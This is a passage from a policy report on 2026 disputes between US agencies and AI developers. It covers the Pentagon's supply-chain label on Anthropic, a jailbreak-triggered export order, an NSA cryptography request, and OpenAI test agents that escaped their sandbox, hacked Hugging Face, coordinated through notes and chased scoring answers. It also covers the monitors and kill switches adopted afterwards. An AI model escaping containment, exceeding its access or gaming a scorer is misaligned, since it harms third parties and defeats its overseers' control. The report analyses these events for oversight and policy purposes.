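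The second designation survived, however. The Pentagon made it under a broader 2018 law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that law.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
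| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |
| Latest position | Struck down | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

### Why two courts disagreed

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government did not dispute this. By the summer it was arguing instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that the government could no longer trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic had no proper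 chance to respond beforehand, and that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like the covert sabotage that § 3252 addresses.

The government's behaviour counted against it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with the company. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered a milder measure.

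The D.C. Circuit's majority asked whether the Pentagon had reason to fear what Anthropic might do, whatever its motives. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". But Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the armed forces cannot use an old version forever. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It considered the late notice harmless because Anthropic had objected afterwards and Hegseth had rejected its objections on 3 June.

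Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the word "manipulate" in the law means deception and does not cover a contractor who openly enforces limits on how its product is used. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand, but they are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, including the President's order and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, and the language of both posts supports her view. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance. But the majority's explanation fits the timing about equally well, because the refusal and the public criticism came in the same statement on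 26 February.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as public reports show, the second designation was still in force in early December.

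### The government's case

The administration mainly argues that elected officials should set the limits on the armed forces. Nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that limit the military. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it. A supplier that writes its own limits into a contract is deciding public policy, even if those limits are wise, and the next supplier might choose unwise ones.

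The second argument concerns dependence. Katsas called the prospect of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail "deeply sobering". Michael was thinking of an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the one in January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. But a commander can't easily rely on a supplier's reassurances when planning an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and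 decline its business.

Amodei conceded much of the first argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Both courts' reasoning also leaves the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The disagreement is over how far the government may go beyond that. The government had a plausible reason for a formal exclusion, because Claude also reached the Pentagon through its contractors, and checking every use would have been slow and expensive. That reason does not justify banning Claude at the housing finance agency or forbidding contractors to use it in unrelated work. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

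The worry about future versions deserves more weight than Lin gave it. Tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety researchers have a similar worry about models that help train their successors. But the worry about future versions applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's.

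### How hostility could weaken coordination

Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has tampered with the training of the next. Telling the government brings the company some expected benefit *B*, such as expert help or a warning that makes its rivals check for the same fault. If *p* is the chance that officials punish the company for what it reveals, and *C* is what the punishment would cost, the company volunteers the news only if

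*B* > *p* × *C*.

To use invented figures, if a reprisal would cost $3 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, speaking up must be worth more than $150 million. The events of February and March probably raised companies' estimates of both the probability of a reprisal (*p*) and its cost (*C*), because officials acted within a day of Amodei's public refusal and tried to extend their measures well beyond defence contracts. Lin's ruling should have lowered *C* again by striking down the widest measures.

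The condition leaves out the penalty for staying silent, which matters where a law such as SB 53 requires reporting. If *q* is the chance that the concealment is discovered and *D* is the penalty for it, the company reports when *B* + *qD* is greater than *pC*. A government can therefore get companies to report more bad news by making reprisals less likely or by punishing concealment more reliably.

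The Pentagon used candid remarks against Anthropic. At a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. In his memo, Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The Pentagon also treated the executive's question about the January operation as evidence that Anthropic might make its software stop working. A cautious lawyer at another company might well conclude that staff should ask fewer questions and put less in writing, but this is an inference, and nobody has shown that a company did so.

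Anthropic continued to disclose information about its work after the designation. In April it briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making the model available outside the company. It also published a report on automated AI R&D in June and disclosed a training pause. These disclosures count against a strong version of the argument, but they can't show what Anthropic or its competitors held back, and Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to publish. The Pentagon had also punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, or for criticising the government, rather than for reporting a dangerous model. If the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, a company could report safety problems freely as long as it accepted the government's terms.

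Hostility also makes promises harder to believe. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work while the two limits were in force, then cited the company's insistence on limits as part of the threat. A developer might reasonably doubt that the government's other assurances would last. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company slows down if it is confident enough that its rival will too. A government could provide that confidence by promising to restrain the rival, but only if the company believed the promise.

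The government also distrusted Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that the company might secretly alter future models whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If so, the threat was badly designed, because a penalty changes a company's behaviour only if the company can avoid it by complying. According to the majority, agreeing to the clause would have been enough to avoid punishment. If that is right, Hegseth may have made later threats more believable by carrying out this one, which would help any pacing agreement that relies on penalties.

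Another danger is that officials come to prefer companies that cause them no trouble. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms. Officials could easily go on to favour developers that report few safety problems over those that report many, though the record does not show them doing so. Anthropic's two limits concerned how customers use a finished model, and a company can accept every lawful use while being careful about how it trains the next one. The value of Anthropic's technology also seems to have outweighed officials' irritation fairly quickly. In April, less than two months after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, and Amodei was discussing further collaboration at the White House.

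Companies and their staff may also become less willing to give officials access to models and research. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Several trade associations wrote that their members feared the same treatment. These predictions came from people who wanted Anthropic to win. In the short run, many employees of its competitors became more outspoken. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes briefs for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges. Dean Ball signed another, a few months before he joined OpenAI. The docket lists one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer.

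Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. On 29 September, four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open hostility therefore prevented neither technical cooperation nor a political agreement, at least a voluntary one. It is harder to tell whether the hostility made the cooperation worse. A company may sign because it trusts the government or because it fears the consequences of not signing, and observers can't tell which from the signature. The difference would show only when one side had to make a significant sacrifice, such as stopping a training run and letting inspectors confirm it.

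### The risk of getting too close

Friendly relations also carry a risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency that should oversee an industry begins to serve it instead. An agency that relies on a company's model to defend its networks will find it awkward to order that company to stop training the next one. Free help and early briefings can inform officials, but can also lead them to see the risks as the company does. Staff who expect to work in the industry later have another reason to be lenient. No evidence from the Anthropic dispute shows an agency weakening its oversight in return for access, so for now this too is an inference, though Ball's worry that the industry might capture private auditors has the same basis.

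Capture and hostility can also occur together. If officials can punish a critic at will, other companies have a reason to seek their favour, and those that win it may face easy inspections while the critic faces harsh ones. Michael's two roles show how this could happen. He was negotiating a contract with Anthropic when he assessed the risk it posed, and he described the company as hostile. An official in the same position who badly wanted the contract could just as easily have overlooked a real danger. The Pentagon's rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no contract to negotiate.

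## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the December request on cryptography

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign national. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone within hours. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. The NSA's reported request is the closer precedent for a halt to automated AI R&D because it concerned research inside the companies, whereas Commerce used the law to control who could use finished models.

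### The order and the dispute over its reason

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the directive.

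The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic understood that someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. It said these were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

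David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the other side of the story, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

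These accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had, but both could be accurate, since officials may have made their request orally and Anthropic acknowledged receiving verbal evidence. The accounts also contradict each other on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

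In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That is sensible when the danger is urgent and the suspension is short, but less so if GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do the same things.

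Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His comment made it easier to see the order as another punishment, as did reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would no longer need a licence to provide Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter". The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension had lasted 19 days.

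Lutnick confirmed the change on X and said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts, the Free Press Journal reported.

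Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own AI testing centre, tested the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the department praised safeguards that another part had judged too weak to leave in place. Commerce could have asked CAISI for that assessment before sending the letter. The speed of the repair suggests that a written deadline for a fix might have worked, at least if a few weeks' delay was safe enough.

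OpenAI soon had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials decided that the model had capabilities like those that had prompted the Anthropic order. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported this in late July and mentioned no formal order. The delay weakens the theory that officials were simply targeting Anthropic, although OpenAI never had to withdraw a model already in use.

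### What export controls can reach

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

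The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, showed that the order fit poorly with the rules behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. That rule covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to citizens of every foreign country unless they were lawful US residents. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and fits the subject better.

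The clearest case of an export is sending a model's weights abroad. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce could therefore stop a foreign engineer at Anthropic from handling the weights. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users.

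Commerce could instead try to control what a model produces. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. But Commerce's letter named the two models and no particular outputs. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

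Harvard Law Review objects mainly to the broadest theory, which treats any use of the model as an export. It calls this a considerable stretch, since Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The counterargument is that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23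 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

None of these theories gives the government much control over a company's use of a model to build the next one. An export must cross a border or reach a foreign recipient, and neither happens when American staff run Claude in an American data centre to write its successor's training code. Commerce could hinder the work by barring foreign researchers or refusing a licence to move the weights to a data centre abroad, but the company could continue with its remaining staff and its AI agents.

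Barring foreign employees could weaken control over AI. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the government's security problem. In a heavily automated laboratory, it would also remove some of the people who check the agents' work while the agents kept running. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff four days before the rest of the controls ended, which removed the part of the order that most directly affected the company's internal work.

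### Safeguards agreed in confidence

The administration had earlier written to a single company, but by August it was negotiating with several. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the two sides were working on safety measures in secret. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts.

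The lawmakers had a point, because in about two months the administration had used an export licence against one company and held back another's release, with few published rules in either case. The companies were also interested in federal contracts, so they were discussing safeguards with a customer they could not easily risk annoying, much as Anthropic had been when it negotiated with the Pentagon.

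Officials have good reason to keep some of this confidential, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But they could still publish the test a model must pass and name the models that have passed it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike. Much of the process may be hidden. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". By his account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

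### The request on cryptography

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. AI systems that are good at mathematics may find shortcuts. In July, Anthropic published two such results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

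The companies were more secretive about later findings. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that around mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

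On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards that rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. The New York Times reported the pause request the next day, citing unnamed sources. According to its account, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop this work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

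VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. But according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. It is therefore uncertain what officials asked for and how firmly.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had responded to the growing alarm with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not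 to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The companies did not announce a pause or mention the reported request. They defended testing their models' ability to break codes as best practice. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read this part of their statement as resistance to limits on research. Restricted access would fit the small-team arrangement the New York Times described, but also a decision to continue the research under better security.

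Secrecy did visible harm that week. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and Johnson describes increasingly dire speculation as a result. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a US official eventually felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food.

### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people already use. But she separates caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have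 tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed alongside her article.)

The strength of her argument depends on timing. Suppose replacing a weak cipher takes three years and a hostile state would find the weakness on its own in four. If an American laboratory finds it today and warns everyone, defenders finish a year early. If spies steal the laboratory's method after one year, attackers have two years to use it. With no research and no warning, the hostile state can start reading messages after four years, and others might not notice.

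Research therefore looks better than a pause unless theft is likely or defenders would replace the cipher anyway. Both conditions may have held to some degree in December, since officials were worried about theft and the NSA had already told everyone to move to new ciphers. Defenders would then learn less from further attacks on the old ciphers than they had from the first ones, but attacks on the replacements would still be valuable. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Goldwasser judged that it would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems, but engineers would want to know about this kind of weakness before they finish replacing the old ciphers worldwide.

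Her argument applies less well to automated AI R&D. A flaw in a cipher exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and finding it early lets people repair it, whereas a dangerous successor model exists only if somebody builds it. Her doubt that discoveries can be contained also applies to AI R&D, because foreign developers could continue while American ones paused.

### What the two episodes suggest about halting automated research

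| | June export order | Reported cryptography request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign access to two finished models | Research inside the companies |
| Speed | Models offline within hours | Private talks from the summer, and a request weeks before the public heard of it |
| Legal basis | Export law, on a doubtful reading | None made public |
| Source of the evidence | Reportedly Amazon, which told the government | The companies themselves |
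| Public knowledge | Anthropic announced the order the same day | Press reports from unnamed sources, which the NSA disputes |
| Outcome | Access restored after 19 days | Restricted access, with no pause announced |

The order was faster, but it would be a poor model for stopping automated research because export law barely covers that work. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create a proper framework if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the order, Amodei had similarly called for the government to be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Like tests before release, that power might not cover a company's internal use of a model. Nolan reported that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never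 intended to release.

A request can cover a company's internal work without a new law because it relies on the company's consent. Consent was probably easy to give in this case, since code-breaking is a narrow subject and Chen had reportedly told OpenAI's staff to avoid it. Automated R&D is a large part of how these companies now make progress, so a company that willingly paused code-breaking work might not agree to pause automated R&D.

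Confidentiality would also matter more. A company that stops work on ciphers loses little if its rival continues, but one that stops automating its research would need assurance that its rival will stop too, as in the stag hunt. A private request doesn't provide that assurance, and if the agency later disputes having made the request, nobody can hold a rival to it. OpenAI and Anthropic at least made the same promises publicly in their joint statement, though they offered no way to check them.

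Both companies reported their cryptographic findings to the government even though officials had punished Anthropic in March and shut off its models in June. This is evidence that companies will share dangerous discoveries even with a hostile government. But the weaknesses were in public mathematics, and reporting them did not make either company look careless. A developer that caught its own model tampering with a successor would be closer to Anthropic's position in June, when evidence of a fault in its product led to an immediate shutdown. The government could make such a report less risky by promising in advance to allow a fixed period for repairs, except when the danger is urgent.

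## OpenAI's escaped models, its training pauses and the European inquiries

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models also got into a customer's application on Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider. Nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI then halted parts of its frontier work several times between July and October, without an order from any government.

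### How the models got out

OpenAI had switched off many of its models' usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for the answers elsewhere, and some guessed that Hugging Face might hold them. OpenAI gave a full account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

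Many of the agents already had the right answer by then, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer.

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another notes on an internal server and began dividing up the work. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Testing each agent alone might not reveal this kind of failure.

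The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This matters for automated AI R&D because agents that do research need to work on such clusters. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training had rewarded the cheating, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

### What people inside OpenAI already knew

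An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Within days, a team inside OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

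In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal server they used for messages. The security team closed one gap and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. On 16 July Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI's security staff began investigating after an alert on 19 July and traced the intrusion to their own models the next day, almost eight weeks after the first escape.

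If a government official had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether any model had escaped, they might therefore have given an honest but wrong answer. A duty to report incidents would not have helped much unless it also required the company to pass warnings from the teams that saw them to its leaders. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

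### The pauses

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. OpenAI wrote on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly and reviewed the other jobs one by one.

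OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.) It did not give the exact dates, so it is unclear whether Altman meant this pause or the earlier halt.

The breach was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Under its own safety rules, it had to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

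A research model then exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access. It reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

| Period | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the July breach | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | A limited way of running code, restored fairly quickly |
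| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Training resumed with stronger containment |

The September escape was less serious than July's, and OpenAI responded much faster, but the escape happened after two months of work on containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had also failed.

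### The controls in place by November

OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. In October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it had listed the teams' findings, including new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach.

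A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision by a person or an automated monitor to halt a job. In *Control Room*, OpenAI explains that the system also stops output if it fails, which should leave the models switched off. The 35 seconds don't include the time before the decision, which accounted for almost all of the delay in July.

OpenAI also wants a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines it published were a first step towards that standard.

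At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must now pass one review before employees use the model outside the research environment and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The first review matters more for recursive self-improvement (RSI). Once a model passes it, employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems. An agent helping to build its successor would probably work under these looser conditions, where OpenAI relies on the model's good behaviour and on monitors to catch problems.

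OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. The monitoring depends partly on reading the models' reasoning, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said does not always give an accurate picture of a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI stopped important work for days or weeks without obvious lasting harm, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November. But the company reported great cost and delays to its frontier research, and said the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not published a figure for the competitive harm.

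A longer pause would use up more of a company's lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both normally move at the same speed. A 12-day pause uses up about an eighth of that lead, while a three-month pause uses up all of it. If AI is speeding up research, the rival also gains more in the third month than in the first. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether it could stop for months while others carried on.

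The pauses were short and narrow, mostly covering reinforcement learning and tests in which models could use tools. Smaller training runs continued in August, when OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments. The company had therefore not paused AI research as a whole, and an agreement to pace RSI would have to specify whether it covered such experiments.

The pauses also had a fairly clear end, because engineers could find the gaps, close them and test the repairs. If OpenAI had paused because it could not tell whether a model was hiding its intentions, nobody could have said when training would restart, and the pressure to resume would have kept growing.

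OpenAI's competitors did not automatically follow its lead. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue. It later disclosed a pause too. OpenAI has since called for the labs to act jointly and for governments to help with monitoring and coordination, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

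### Who could check that training had stopped

OpenAI named no outsider who had confirmed the August pause when it announced it, and said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. CrowdStrike, a security company, had helped establish what the models did inside and outside OpenAI's network. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated why the models behaved as they did. These investigators knew far more than the public, but OpenAI had not asked them to certify that particular training runs had stopped.

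A company that supplies OpenAI with computing power might notice if a large training run ended, but it could not easily tell a pause from a switch to other work, because OpenAI could use the same chips for smaller experiments. Employees would know the difference. Many spoke publicly about the pace of AI in a letter they published a week after the disclosure, but a treaty or law could hardly depend on whistleblowers alone.

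State authorities can demand evidence from AI developers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of developing AI without adequate safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). The state alleges that the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches*, 2026).

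These are allegations, and the count may include minor events. In late July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, which could be true even if there were 80 smaller incidents. Still, outsiders who relied on the company's public statements would not have known about most of the cases the state describes.

The suit could make other companies less willing to report incidents, or more willing. The number came from OpenAI itself, so a company may fear that what it tells an attorney general will end up in a complaint. But the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, which makes it riskier to stay silent. A rule that gave some protection to companies that reported promptly would reduce the fear of reporting and keep the risk of hiding incidents.

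OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). This might let outsiders see some future pauses, though a prototype with no planned release, like the one in July, would not go through that testing.

### The European Commission's powers and questions

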